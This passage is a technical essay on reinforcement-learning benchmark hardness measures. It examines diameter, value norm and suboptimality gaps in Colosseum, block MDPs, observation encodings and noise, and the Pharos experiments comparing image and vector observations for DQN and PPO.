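C = max over (s, a) of √Var[ V\*(s′) ], with s′ drawn from P(· | s, a).

The environmental value norm is the largest standard deviation, over all states and actions, of the value of the next state. If an action can lead to a very good cell or a very bad one, an agent has to try it many times to estimate its value accurately. If all the possible next states have similar values, a few tries are enough, even when the moves are highly random. When moves are deterministic, each action has one outcome and the norm is zero.

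On the four by four board from the beginning, ordinary cells give a reward of 0.1 and good corners give 1. If the task runs without end or discount, each step spent outside a good corner loses 0.9. With p_lazy = 0.3, being one cell further away takes 1.43 extra steps on average, so neighbouring cells differ in value by about 1.3. An attempted move ends in one of two such cells, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so the standard deviation of the next cell's value is about 0.6.

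The sum of the reciprocals of the suboptimality gaps also concerns estimation. With the gap written as Δ(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), the measure is

Σ 1/Δ(s, a), over all pairs with Δ(s, a) ≠ 0.

Small gaps make the sum large, because it takes a lot of data to tell two nearly equal actions apart. They make a task harder if the agent has to find the single best action, but easier if a nearly optimal policy is good enough, because a mistake then loses very little.

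The measure is also numerically fragile. On SimpleGrid's four by four board that pays 0.5 in ordinary cells, the sum is about 73 when moves are deterministic. Two central cells are equally far from both good corners, and from each of them all four compass moves are equally good. If p_rand is raised to 0.01, moves toward the edge become worse than moves toward the centre by about 0.002, because a random step near the edge can end in a bad corner. Four gaps that were zero, and so didn't count, now add about 500 each, and the sum rises to roughly 2,000 although the task has barely changed.

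Colosseum's *Empirical hardness analysis* gives 361.30 for this board. Adding 0.1 to every gap and including the best actions in the sum gives a very close figure, so the package probably adds a constant to the gaps to keep them away from zero. If so, about 300 of the 361 come from the thirty actions that are optimal or as good as optimal.

The diameter, the value norm and the gaps do not depend on the variance of the rewards, so the fifty-fold increase on MG-Empty slows learning without changing any of them. Conserva and Rauber point out that almost all measures based on values have this limitation. One exception adds the variance of the reward to the variance of the next state's value.

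### Four scenarios

To test how well these numbers track the difficulty agents have, Conserva and Rauber varied one parameter at a time in five families (MG-Empty, SimpleGrid, FrozenLake, RiverSwim and DeepSea). Across four scenarios, they increased p_rand, p_lazy, size, and size with p_rand held at 0.1. The tutorial version of the experiment varies both probabilities from 0 to 0.6 on an 8×8 SimpleGrid, and the side length from 4 to 10.

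They compared the measures with the regret of a strong agent, typically PSRL in episodic tasks and UCRL2 in tasks without episodes. UCRL2 plans for the most favourable MDP that fits its data. They tuned the agent separately for each MDP, trying 120 random settings for 200,000 steps on three seeds, so that the remaining regret would reflect the environment rather than poor tuning. The results cover 12 seeds. They scaled regret so that 0 means playing the best policy throughout and 1 the worst, and scaled each measure so that its smallest value is 0 and its largest 1, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

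| | Raising p_rand or p_lazy | Enlarging the board |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | Rises faster than linearly | Rises almost linearly |
| Environmental value norm | Mostly falls | Rises, ever more slowly |
| Sum of reciprocal gaps | Rises slightly faster than linearly | Rises almost linearly |
| Regret of the tuned agent | Rises faster than linearly on the open grids | Rises faster than linearly, but less steeply |

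The diameter overstated the effect of randomness, growing more steeply than the agent's regret. Conserva and Rauber attribute the difference to estimation becoming easier as randomness increased. The diameter understated the effect of size, growing more slowly than regret. Conserva and Rauber describe the diameter's growth as almost linear in the number of states, but on a grid this has to mean the side length. As a SimpleGrid's side goes from 4 to 10, its diameter goes from 6 to 18, while the number of cells goes from 16 to 100. The tutorial's code varies the side length but labels the axis "Number of states".

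Size and randomness affected the families differently. Enlarging MG-Empty hurt the agent more than enlarging SimpleGrid, because in a large MG-Empty grid the agent has to coordinate many turns with its forward moves. FrozenLake is already so slippery that extra randomness had little effect. In RiverSwim without episodes, regret hardly changed with randomness, because an agent that slips continues from where it is. With episodes, regret rose, because a slip can mean starting again from the first state.

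The value norm is the weak point of the experiment. Conserva and Rauber say it falls because the values of neighbouring states become closer as moves get more random. But the norm is zero on a deterministic grid, so it has to rise before it can fall. On the endless four by four board it never falls as p_lazy increases, rising from 0 to about 0.6 at p_lazy = 0.3 and about 0.95 at 0.5. Colosseum's own output is also odd. It gives a norm of 0.50 for the board with p_rand = 0.01, but the formula can't give more than 0.1 there, because 99.2% of the probability falls on one outcome and the possible next cells differ in value by at most about 1. The package may be computing a related but different quantity, perhaps the size of a typical one-step change in value, which is 0.5 on that board.

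### One parameter, two difficulties

The argument that randomness makes estimation easier follows from the formula for p_rand, without the value norm. The random part of the transition is the same for every action, so it cancels when two actions are compared, and the remaining difference is multiplied by 1 − p_rand. At p_rand = 0.5, the choice of action has half the effect on the transition that it has at p_rand = 0. At 1, all policies get the same reward and there is nothing to learn. Raising p_rand also lengthens the trip across the grid, so states become harder to reach while good behaviour becomes easier to work out. The agent's score reflects both effects.

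Conserva and Rauber say the same of p_lazy, except that laziness never helps an agent explore. On SimpleGrid, the effect of laziness on estimation depends on the horizon. In a short episode, a lazy agent may run out of time before it reaches a corner, so a wrong turn matters less. If the task never ends and future rewards count in full, the gaps don't shrink at all. The gap for standing still on an ordinary cell of the four by four board is 0.9 whether p_lazy is 0 or 0.5, because a move succeeds less often but is worth correspondingly more when it does.

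Rajan and colleagues designed the settings of MDP Playground to be independent. In Colosseum one can also change p_rand without changing the size, but doing so affects more than one kind of difficulty, which complicates that approach. If an agent's regret rises by a tenth when p_rand goes from 0.1 to 0.3, the extra randomness may have had little effect, or the agent may have explored much worse but lost less by each mistake. The regret alone can't distinguish the two.

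Some changes better separate exploration difficulty from estimation difficulty. For a task that is hard to explore and easy to estimate, Conserva and Rauber suggest a large grid with both probabilities at zero. Raising the average reward in some states can make estimation harder without changing the diameter, because the transitions stay the same. It increases the value norm most where the next state is least certain. Widening the spread of the rewards would also make estimation harder, though no measure in the package would reflect it.

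### Why there is no complete measure

Ideally, a single number would rank MDPs by difficulty. Conserva and Rauber call a measure θ complete, for a class of MDPs and a criterion such as regret, if θ(M₁) > θ(M₂) always implies that a near-optimal agent does worse on M₁ than on M₂. A near-optimal agent is one that matches the best guarantee theoretically possible for the class, and the comparison ignores logarithmic factors.

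No existing measure fully captures how hard a grid is. The diameter leaves out the rewards, and the two value-based measures leave out how long it takes to reach a state. None of them includes the criterion used to judge the agent, though the same grid can be harder under one criterion than another. Regret counts every poor step during learning, so the agent has to stop revisiting bad cells, whereas an agent judged only by how soon it finds a good policy can explore without regard to the rewards it loses.

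The nearest candidate is the gap-visitation complexity, which Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson proposed in 2022. Its main term is 1/(w × Δ²), where Δ is the gap for an action and w is the probability that a policy gets to try it at a given step. The term is large when a decision is both close and hard to reach. A near-tie behind two doors therefore matters much more than the same near-tie in the middle of the board, where the agent passes all the time. The measure works only for tasks with a fixed horizon, it depends on how close to optimal the final policy has to be, and there is no efficient way to compute it.

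The tuned agent in the four scenarios stood in for a complete measure. Conserva and Rauber acknowledge that it is an imperfect substitute because PSRL and UCRL2 have their own strengths and weaknesses.

### Choosing twenty environments

Conserva and Rauber had no complete measure of difficulty, so they built their benchmark on two incomplete ones. They used the diameter as a proxy for visitation complexity and the value norm as a proxy for estimation complexity. They sampled environments with many different parameters, kept those with a diameter below 100 and a value norm below 3.5, and chose a set spread as widely as possible over the two measures. The chosen environments have diameters from 20 to 100.

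The 80 MDPs are divided into four lists of twenty, one for each combination of episodic or non-episodic and ergodic or communicating. The ergodic lists all use p_rand above zero, up to 0.7 on one MG-Empty grid.

Although the 80 environments differ in diameter and value norm, many of them pose similar tasks. MG-Empty accounts for 25, SimpleGrid for 14 and MG-Rooms for 12, so in nearly two thirds the agent only has to find its way around a grid. FrozenLake appears five times and MG-DoorKey never. The spread in value norm is also less certain than the spread in diameter, given the package's odd figure for the small SimpleGrid. For a few environments, the value norm follows directly from the formula. The three DeepSea grids in the non-episodic communicating list have sides of 35 or 40, but their moves are deterministic, so their value norm is 0 regardless of size.

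## One grid state in six encodings, with noise added

A 25 by 25 grid has the same diameter whether the agent receives a cell number, a pair of coordinates or a picture. The measures that Colosseum computes depend on states, transitions and rewards, not on the observation. Conserva and Rauber say that when the number of states is large or infinite, there is no theory of hardness outside a few restricted settings. Block MDPs connect the small and large cases because they combine a small hidden grid with observations of any size.

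### The block condition

*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name "block MDP". A block MDP has a finite set of hidden states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) and an emission function q(x | s), which gives the probability of observation x in state s. At each step the environment draws an observation from q, the agent chooses an action, and the environment draws the next hidden state from p. The number of possible observations can be infinite.

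This is true of any partially observable task. A block MDP also requires that each observation occur in only one state, so the observations fall into separate blocks, one for each state.

Suppose the agent on the four by four board observes its coordinates, each with a random error between −0.4 and 0.4. Rounding an observation from cell (1,2) always gives (1,2), and the same holds for every other cell. Each observation can therefore come from only one cell, which makes the task a block MDP. If the errors range from −0.6 to 0.6, a reading of 1.5 can come from a true coordinate of 1 or 2, so the task is no longer a block MDP.

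When the condition holds, a decoding function maps every observation to its state, though the agent has to discover that function. The agent needs no memory, because the current observation determines the cell. It could in principle treat each observation as a separate state, but a tabular agent that did so would rarely meet the same state twice and would learn almost nothing.

Colosseum's *Non-Tabular Benchmarking* page takes the term "block MDP" from Du and colleagues but leaves out their condition on observations. Its definition allows any distribution of observations in any state, so some of the environments that Colosseum calls block MDPs don't meet the original definition.

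### How to recover a hidden state

Du and colleagues propose an algorithm that identifies a state by how the agent got there. For each step of the episode in turn, it learns which states exist and how to reach them.

Suppose every episode on the four by four board starts at (1,1), and the algorithm has learned to recognise the five cells the agent can occupy after one step. It visits those five cells about equally often, takes a random action in each, and records the previous cell, the action and the new observation. It then trains a model to predict the previous cell and the action from the new observation alone.

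If the agent is now in the corner (0,0), it must have moved left from (0,1) or up from (1,0). The two are equally common, so the best prediction is 50% for each. All observations from that corner lead to this same prediction, however different they look. Observations from any other cell lead to a different prediction, because without randomness a given move from a given cell has only one result. The algorithm groups similar predictions and treats each group as a state. It then estimates the transition probabilities between these states, computes a policy for reaching each new one, and goes on to the next step.

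The method needs a model that can represent the right decoding function, and it needs states with distinguishable histories. Random moves make the histories more alike. For example, if p_rand is above zero, a move left from (0,1) can also end in (1,1) or (0,2). The theoretical bound on the number of episodes rises as the histories become more similar, so p_rand can make observations harder to decode without changing them. The bound also rises with the number of hidden states, the number of actions and the episode length, but it doesn't depend on the number of possible observations.

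Du and colleagues tested the algorithm on a "combination lock" with up to about 50 steps, three hidden states at each step and four actions. Without random moves, 2ᴴ of the 4ᴴ action sequences of length H can lead to a reward. In one variant, the observation is a one-hot code for the state followed by H random bits. The bits are irrelevant, but with H = 50 they have about a quadrillion combinations, too many for a table of observations. The block condition still holds because the first three numbers always identify the state.

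For comparison, they ran ordinary Q-learning with direct access to the hidden states. It could not solve locks of 15 or more steps within 100,000 episodes, because it explored at random. The decoding algorithm saw only the observations but did exponentially better, because a good exploration strategy helped more on these locks than knowing the state.

### Six observations of one cell

Colosseum has six emission maps, and its documentation shows the output of each for the same state. The example is a four by four SimpleGrid with high rewards in the top-left and bottom-right corners, and the agent is on cell (1,1).

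| Emission map | Observation | Numbers on a 4×4 board | Numbers on an n×n board |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | a 1 followed by fifteen 0s | 16 | n² |
| Linear in the optimal value | 0.25, 0.64, 0.37, −0.11, … | 10 | no fixed relation to n |
| Linear in the random policy's value | 0.25, −0.19, 0.03, 0.18, … | 10 | no fixed relation to n |
| Coordinates | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Image matrix | one code for each cell | 16 | n² |
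| One-hot tensor | four 0s and 1s for each cell | 64 | 4n² |

**One-hot** encoding identifies only the cell. Cell (1,1) would be number 5 counting from the top left, but its 1 is in the first position because Colosseum uses its own internal numbering. All the vectors are equally far apart, so they don't show which cells are neighbours. A linear function of a one-hot vector is equivalent to a table with one weight per cell. A neural network has little to generalise from, as in DeepSea.

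**Linear in the optimal value.** Some fixed weighted sum of the ten numbers equals the optimal value V\* in every state. A learner that knew this would have to find ten weights instead of sixteen values, and the saving could be far greater on a larger board. The definition would even allow a single number, V\* itself. A testbed must solve the MDP before it can produce such features. They favour linear learners, but a cell's value doesn't show which action leads to a better cell. The action values that DQN estimates aren't guaranteed to be linear in these features.

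**Linear in the random policy's value.** With these features, a linear function can represent the value of acting at random, which Colosseum also computes from the MDP. They suit an agent that evaluates its early, nearly random behaviour. As its policy improves, its values change, and a linear function may no longer represent them.

On this board, however, even the random policy's values are useful for choosing actions. If the task runs without end, they are highest near the good corners and lowest near the bad ones, and moving to the neighbour with the highest value is optimal from every cell. An agent that had learned these values and the effects of its actions would need only one round of policy improvement to act optimally.

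**Coordinates.** The agent receives 1 and 2 because Colosseum counts columns from the left and rows from the bottom. The encoding has two numbers however large the board is, and neighbouring cells have similar coordinates. It doesn't show where the rewards are.

Coordinates don't help a linear learner on this board. The optimal values are high in two opposite corners and low in the other two, with no overall trend from left to right or top to bottom, so the best linear fit is a constant. A neural network can represent the pattern and apply what it learns in one cell to nearby cells.

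**Image matrix.** Each cell has a code, with 0 for empty, 1 for the agent, 2 for a good corner and 3 for a bad one. The rows of the example are 2 0 0 3, 0 1 0 0, 0 0 0 0 and 3 0 0 2. The agent can see the whole board, including the rewarding corners, so the encoding suits convolutional networks, which detect local patterns. But the codes are arbitrary, so a network has to learn to ignore the fact that the agent's code lies halfway between those for an empty cell and a good corner.

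**One-hot tensor.** The tensor replaces each code with four numbers, one each for empty, agent, good corner and bad corner, exactly one of which is 1. This removes the false ordering but makes the observation four times as long. One of the four layers marks only the agent's position, so the tensor contains a one-hot vector laid out as the grid. A linear learner can therefore use the tensor, and a convolutional network can also use the grid's geometry.

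The differences in length grow quickly with board size. On a 25 by 25 board, a network with 50 units in its first layer needs 100 input weights for the coordinates, 31,250 for the one-hot vector and 125,000 for the tensor.

### Four kinds of noise

Colosseum adds noise to every entry of its observations. The noise can follow a Gaussian or a Student's t distribution, and it can be independent or correlated across entries, which gives four kinds.

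Independent Gaussian noise is the simplest kind. Colosseum gives it a standard deviation of 0.1 by default. Most errors are moderate and have no pattern the agent could learn. This noise tests whether the agent can treat slightly different observations as the same cell.

For correlated Gaussian noise, the package draws one covariance matrix and uses it for the whole run. If the errors in two coordinates are always equal, for example, each coordinate is unreliable but their difference is exact. This noise type tests whether an agent can learn such patterns, which would let it remove much of the noise.

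Student's t noise has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. Colosseum uses three degrees of freedom by default, so about 1.5% of errors exceed 5 in absolute value. With a sixteen-entry one-hot vector, whose clean entries are all 0 or 1, more than a fifth of observations contain at least one such error. Student's t noise therefore tests whether a network can handle extreme inputs. The correlated version combines heavy tails with a fixed covariance structure.

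The default Student's t noise has three degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1.73, about seventeen times that of the default Gaussian noise, so switching from Gaussian to Student's t to study heavy tails also makes the noise much larger. The independent version of the Student's t noise has no scale setting, so a fair comparison would use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.73. With coordinates as the observation, the best guess between two neighbouring cells would then be wrong 39% of the time under Gaussian noise and 33% under Student's t, because most t-distributed errors are smaller than Gaussian ones with the same standard deviation, although a few are very large.

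For correlated noise, Colosseum again uses 0.1, but to scale the variance instead of the standard deviation. It uses SciPy to draw the covariance matrix from a Wishart distribution, a standard way of generating random covariance matrices. The average matrix is proportional to the distribution's degrees of freedom, which SciPy requires to be at least the number of entries in the observation. The average variance of each entry is therefore at least 0.1 times that number. This minimum corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.45 for the two coordinates, 1.26 for a one-hot vector with sixteen entries and 2.53 for the tensor with 64.

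This noise is large but often easy to remove. For example, with the one-hot vector and the minimum degrees of freedom, an agent trying to tell two neighbouring cells apart picks the wrong one about 29% of the time if it compares only the entries for those cells. An agent that knows the covariance can use the other fourteen entries to estimate the errors in those two. For a typical covariance matrix, it is wrong only about once in 2,000 observations.

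None of these types of noise depends on what the agent does. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark and taxonomy for random environments, reviews work in which an adversary chooses how to disturb the observations. It concludes that these studies have found vulnerabilities to particular kinds of noise, but that the field lacks a unified set of tests.

### The same noise, different difficulty

Suppose an experimenter adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 to every entry. The agent is on one of two neighbouring empty cells and has to work out which.

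The best way to tell two cells apart is to choose the one whose clean observation is closer to what the agent received. If the two clean observations are a distance d apart, this fails when noise pushes the observation more than d/2 towards the wrong one. The noise has standard deviation σ along any direction, so the error probability is Φ(−d/(2σ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

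With coordinates, one number changes by 1 between the two cells, so d = 1 and the guess is wrong with probability Φ(−1), or 16%. With one-hot vectors, one entry falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, so d = √2 and the error is 8%. The image matrix gives the same result for two empty cells, because the agent's code moves in the same way. In the tensor, the agent's mark moves in one layer and the mark for an empty cell moves in another, so four entries change, d = 2 and the error is 2%. For the two linear maps, d and the error depend on the particular features.

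A σ of 0.5 is therefore about seven times as likely to cause a mistake with coordinates as with the tensor. For a 16% error rate under all three encodings, σ must be 0.5 for coordinates, 0.71 for one-hot vectors and 1 for the tensor.

This comparison involves only two cells, and a real agent has to consider the whole board. If every cell is equally likely, the best guess from a single observation is wrong this often:

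| Encoding (σ = 0.5) | Two neighbouring cells | All 16 cells of a 4×4 board | All 625 cells of a 25×25 board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 16% | 42% | 52% |
| One-hot | 8% | 41% | 85% |
| One-hot tensor | 2% | 17% | 60% |

On the small board, coordinates and one-hot vectors are almost equally hard to read, and on the large board coordinates are the easiest of the three. With coordinates, a cell has at most four neighbours at distance 1, and enlarging the board adds cells too far away to be confused with it. With one-hot vectors, all 624 other cells are equally close, so each added cell is another chance for an error. The size parameter is supposed to change the dynamics, but it also changes how much damage the noise does, by a different amount for each encoding.

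An agent that misreads its coordinates usually mistakes its cell for an adjacent one, where the same direction of travel is often still good, while an agent that misreads a one-hot vector could mistake its cell for any other. With Colosseum's shuffled actions, however, even a small mistake can do serious harm, because the action that means "right" in one cell may mean "up" in the next.

### When the block condition fails

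Gaussian and Student's t noise is unbounded, so any observation can come from any cell. The block condition therefore fails at any noise level above zero, and the task becomes, strictly speaking, partially observable. In practice, the effect grows gradually with the noise level. At Colosseum's default σ of 0.1, an agent that reads its coordinates optimally would average less than one mistake in a run of 500,000 steps.

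Du and colleagues also tested their algorithm on locks that break the condition. They replaced the random bits with zeros and added Gaussian noise to every entry, including the one-hot code for the state, with σ at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They say these experiments demonstrate that the method is robust. But the violation is mild, since the best guess among the three states is wrong about 1.7% of the time at σ = 0.3 and practically never at 0.1. At σ = 0.5, it would be wrong about 13% of the time, so these tests provide little evidence about how the method handles that much noise.

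With strong noise, an agent benefits from memory. It can track the probability that it is on each cell, updating after every move, instead of relying on the latest observation alone. On the four by four board, moves always succeed, so the agent is only uncertain about which of the four central cells it started on. Every later observation gives more evidence about that.

Under these dynamics, an agent can do well without using its observations. If it alternates between left and up, it reaches the top-left corner from any starting cell in at most four moves and earns 7.975 on average over ten steps. An agent that always knows its cell earns 8.65, so the best possible return at any noise level is between 7.975 and 8.65. The shuffled actions in Colosseum make such a strategy much harder, because no single action moves the agent left in every cell.

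Regret measured against 8.65 therefore includes some unavoidable loss, as it did for the agent that could only sense walls. This loss is negligible at the default noise level but could matter at σ = 0.5.

The hardness measures have a similar problem, because the package computes them on the hidden grid, so they don't change with σ. If the block condition holds or nearly holds, the diameter and the value norm describe the difficulty of the task once the agent has learned to decode its observations, but not the difficulty of learning to decode them.

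Under heavy noise, measures such as the diameter describe a task that the agent doesn't face. The diameter of 68.6 steps on the lazy 25 by 25 board is the length of a trip by an agent that always knows where it is.

The suboptimality gaps show the problem most clearly. With ten steps left on the four by four board, moving up from (1,1) is worth 9.1 and moving down is worth 7.3. From (2,2) the two values are reversed, so the gap is 1.8 in both cells. But if an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in either cell, and expects to find out which after its next move, both moves are worth 8.2 and the gap is zero. A correct measure would have to be calculated over the agent's possible beliefs about its position, and there are infinitely many.

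### Learning from noisy pictures

Even when the block condition holds, a network can create partial observability by merging distinct states in its internal representation. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh et al., 2021) gives an example with four states, two of which the agent's representation treats as one. Based on the current merged state alone, a certain action seems to lead to a particular next state half the time, but an agent that also remembers its previous step can predict the outcome with certainty. The environment is completely predictable, so the apparent randomness comes from the merging.

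Allen and colleagues wanted a network to learn a representation of noisy images that avoids this. Their test environment is a six-by-six grid in which the agent receives a noisy image of its position. They assume that the noise never makes two positions indistinguishable, so the grid is a block MDP.

First, an agent explores at random without rewards, while a network learns to turn images into a short list of numbers. The network trains by predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive images, and whether two images were consecutive.

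Neither the action nor the order is enough by itself to define a good representation. For example, a network could record the row and column only as remainders after division by 3. This is nearly always enough to recognise a move, since a step to the right raises the column's remainder by one (or takes it from 2 back to 0) and a step to the left does the opposite. But four cells of the six by six grid then share each code, so two cells on opposite sides of the board can look like neighbours. The second exercise exposes this error.

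After this training, Allen and colleagues froze the network and trained DQN on its output. The agent did as well as one that received the true coordinates, and better than a DQN trained directly on the images. In this small grid, the noisy images contained all the information the agent needed, and the difficulty was in extracting it. The network learned its representation from random exploration, which easily covers a six by six grid. On a large grid with narrow passages, a randomly moving agent would leave some areas unseen, and the network would not be trained on them.

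The experiment also bears on irrelevant content in observations, such as the random bits in the combination lock or the irrelevant features in MDP Playground. A common way to train a representation is to have a network reconstruct the original image from it. Allen and colleagues argue that this is counterproductive because a perfect reconstruction requires the representation to store every detail, including the noise in a noisy grid. Their own training tasks need only information about movement, so the network can ignore the rest. This helps only if everything that matters affects how the agent moves.

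Vuong (2025), in *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning*, used a ten by ten version of the same environment to test whether it helps to restrict the network's output to a limited set of codes. The network replaces each output with the nearest entry in a list of 50, 100 or 500 codes. The grid has 100 cells, so with 50 codes some cells must share a code, while the longer lists have enough for every cell to have its own. With enough codes, the agent's problem moves back towards the tabular case, because many noisy images of a cell can map to the same code.

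DQN did better with discrete codes than with the continuous representation of Allen and colleagues when the network had trained on 3,000 or 10,000 samples, but the continuous version did best with 30,000. One reason, according to Vuong's theory, is that the number of samples needed for reliable results grows with the square of the number of codes, and a continuous representation behaves like one with a very long list of codes. A short list requires less data but limits the final accuracy. With 10,000 samples, longer lists did better than shorter ones.

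## Pharos: the same environment shown as a vector or as an image

On the six by six grid of Allen and colleagues, DQN learned better from a compressed description of the pictures than from the pictures themselves. Conserva and colleagues looked for similar effects in a wider range of environments. They use the term representation hardness for the difficulty that comes from the form of the observation. They asked whether measures that ignore this difficulty, such as the diameter, can still predict how well a deep agent will do.

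### One table of states, many observations

The Pharos library starts by listing every state of an environment. The experimenter supplies a starting state, a function that computes the next state from a state and an action, and a function that checks whether a state is final. A state is a list of integers, such as the positions of the paddle, the ball and the bricks in a game of Breakout.

The library keeps a queue of states to explore. It takes the first one, tries every action and looks up each result among the states it already knows. A new state gets a number, joins the end of the queue and goes to disk together with the transition that led to it. When the queue is empty, the library has the whole MDP as a table. (The published pseudocode stores a transition only if it leads to a new state. The library presumably stores the others too, since it could not compute values without them.)

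The list of known states takes up most of the memory. A state of 30 integers occupies about 300 bytes in Python, so a hundred million states need more than 30 gigabytes. Pharos therefore keeps the list in a compressed database on disk.

Pharos computes rewards from the stored transitions after it has listed the states, and it computes observations only while an agent is playing. An experimenter can therefore change the rewards or the observations without listing the states again, and two agents that receive different observations still act in the same MDP.

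### Sticky actions

Pharos can make a deterministic environment random in two ways. It can replace the agent's action with a random one, as Colosseum's p_rand does, or use sticky actions, which with a fixed probability repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one.

With sticky actions, the value of a state depends on the agent's previous action. Suppose the agent on the four by four board is on (0,1), next to the top-left corner, with one step remaining and a 25% chance of repeating its previous action. If it arrived by moving left, both its chosen action and a repeat take it into the corner, so the state is worth 1. If it arrived by moving up, a repeat sends it into the wall for a reward of 0.1, so the same state is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775. The value function needs an entry for every pair of state and previous action, which on this board means 80 numbers instead of 16.

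The best action is easier to find. Let W(s, a) be the value of action a actually taking effect in state s, and let q be the chance of a repeat. If the agent's previous action was b, then

V(s, b) = (1 − q) × max over a of W(s, a) + q × W(s, b).

The last term doesn't depend on the agent's current choice, so if the environment repeats whichever action last took effect, the best choice in a cell is the same for every b. An agent without memory can still act optimally, although it can't predict its return exactly.

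### The experiment

Pharos has four classes of environments. In simple_grid the agent walks to a goal, and the experimenter can add rewards and penalties. In frozen_lake the agent also has to avoid holes. The boards in these two classes have fewer than 100 states. The other two classes, freeway and breakout, are simplified Atari games with millions of states. In these the experimenter can change settings such as the number of cars or the width of the paddle.

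Each environment can present its state as an image or as a short vector of numbers. On the grids the vector holds the agent's coordinates, and in the two games it lists many objects. Conserva and colleagues trained DQN on both forms with five seeds each, for 50,000 steps on the small boards and 600,000 in the games. Their appendix gives results for 28 environments, each with no randomness, with random actions and with sticky actions, for a total of 84 settings. They repeated everything with PPO to check that the findings didn't depend on DQN.

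They also ran tabular Q-learning, which did clearly better than DQN on the small boards but didn't solve breakout within the time limit. This difference makes it doubtful that one measure of hardness can work for both algorithms.

These are some of the average returns without added randomness:

| Environment | DQN, image | DQN, vector | PPO, image | PPO, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple_grid, 4×4, first version | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
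| simple_grid, 4×4, second version | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| frozen_lake, 4×4 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| freeway, lane length 11, 20 cars, player speed 1 | 0.12 | −0.60 | −2.77 | 0.01 |
| breakout, height 12, 10 columns, narrow paddle | 49.84 | 34.43 | 11.89 | 3.50 |

The two 4×4 grids have the same label in the appendix and probably differ in their rewards and penalties. The 6×6 and 8×8 grids also come in two versions and show the same pattern. On the first version, DQN scored 0.10 with image observations at every size, with almost no variation between seeds. Scores would probably have varied more if the agents couldn't read the images at all. It seems more likely that the image agents consistently settled for a small reward near the start and the vector agents didn't.

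In freeway and breakout, DQN did better from images than from vectors in 51 of 60 settings. Conserva and colleagues suggest this is because networks tend to learn smooth functions, and a long vector describing many objects is too much like a table. But the advantage means little in freeway, where returns are mostly negative and an agent that never left the kerb would probably score 0. Only two of DQN's 60 average returns in freeway were above zero, both from images.

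### Does PPO agree?

Conserva and colleagues report that the performance of PPO and DQN correlated at 0.81, and conclude that their main findings are not specific to one agent. The results on the small boards support this, since neither agent ever did better with images than with vectors. In breakout, DQN did better with images in 25 of 30 settings and PPO in 19 of 30.

In freeway, DQN did better from images in 26 of 30 settings, while PPO did better from vectors in 23 of 30. A high correlation between the two agents' returns can hide this difference, because returns range from below −100 in some freeway settings to above 50 in breakout. If both agents get high returns in the same games, their returns will correlate well even if they do better with different encodings. So encoding matters for PPO too, but the better encoding for a given game can differ between the two agents.

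The PPO results also raise doubts about what representation hardness consists of. On the second version of the 8×8 grid, PPO scored 0.04 from images when its actions always worked and 0.85 with random actions. The random moves either did the exploring that PPO failed to do or pushed a poor policy to the goal by accident. In either case, the images alone were not the obstacle. The form of the observation probably changed how the agent explored, and therefore whether it learned.

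### Predicting regret from the MDP

The central test is a set of linear regressions that predict DQN's regret. Three of the predictors are properties of the MDP: the logarithms of its diameter, its sum of reciprocal suboptimality gaps, and its effective horizon, which measures how far ahead an agent that explores at random has to search. The first regression also includes a term for the encoding and one for each class of environments.

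R² measures the fit as the share of the variation in regret that the model accounts for. It is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average and 1 for a perfect model.

| Runs in the model | R² | Statistically significant predictors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | None |
| Image runs only | 0.3 | None |
| Vector runs only | 0.6 | Most of the hardness measures |
| frozen_lake only | 0.96 | All three hardness measures |
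| breakout only | 0.92 | Encoding, gaps |
| freeway only | 0.67 | Encoding |
| simple_grid only | 0.42 | Diameter |

Conserva and colleagues conclude that tabular measures are somewhat informative about vector tasks but not very informative about image tasks, and that no fixed combination of them works everywhere. The difference between 0.3 and 0.6 supports the first conclusion.

The low value of 0.09 is partly due to the model's single coefficient for the encoding, which assumes that images add the same amount of regret in every environment. Images raise regret on simple_grid but lower it in the two games, so the effects partly cancel. A model that let the effect of the encoding differ between classes would have fitted better even with the same three measures. The models for single classes allow this difference, but they also have 20 coefficients between them, compared with 8 in the model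 for all classes, and extra coefficients improve the fit to the data used to estimate them.

The 0.96 for frozen_lake calls for even more caution. There are only two lakes, each with three kinds of randomness and two encodings. If each combination gives one data point, the model fits five coefficients to twelve points, and four pure-noise predictors would give an R² of about 0.36 on average.

The frozen_lake results are also hard to reconcile with each other. According to the main text, regret was consistently high for both encodings, and the encoding was not a significant predictor. In the appendix, DQN's returns on the two lakes without added randomness are 0.98 and 0.96 from vectors and 0.00 from images. An agent that learned the task only in its last few thousand steps would have both high regret and a high final return, but this could explain the discrepancy only if it happened on nearly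 every lake.

### What a cleaner comparison would vary

In the Pharos experiments, images go through a convolutional network and vectors through a fully connected one, so any difference in score could come from the data, the network or the match between them. Conserva and colleagues also chose the training settings separately for each class of environments, and those settings may have suited one encoding better than the other.

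The obvious remedy is to cross the two factors. Flattening the picture into a vector and giving it to the fully connected network changes the network but keeps the information the same. The reverse test is to shuffle the pixels the same way every time before they reach the convolutional network. This keeps the picture's size and content but separates neighbouring cells, so any drop in performance shows how much the network relied on the layout. Colosseum's one-hot tensor would also work with both networks.

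Controlling for exploration requires a separate test in which both agents learn from the same stored set of random moves, covering the whole board. Neither can then fail because it never reached the goal, so any remaining difference comes from what they learn from their observations. If the gap on the first 4×4 grid disappeared in this test, the image agent's problem would have been exploration.

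Reward layout and grid size also need to vary separately, and each combination of network and encoding needs the same number of tuning trials. Five seeds are enough when DQN scores 0.10 every time, but not for PPO, whose return with vector observations on one 8×8 grid was 0.66 with a spread of 0.38.

### The effective horizon

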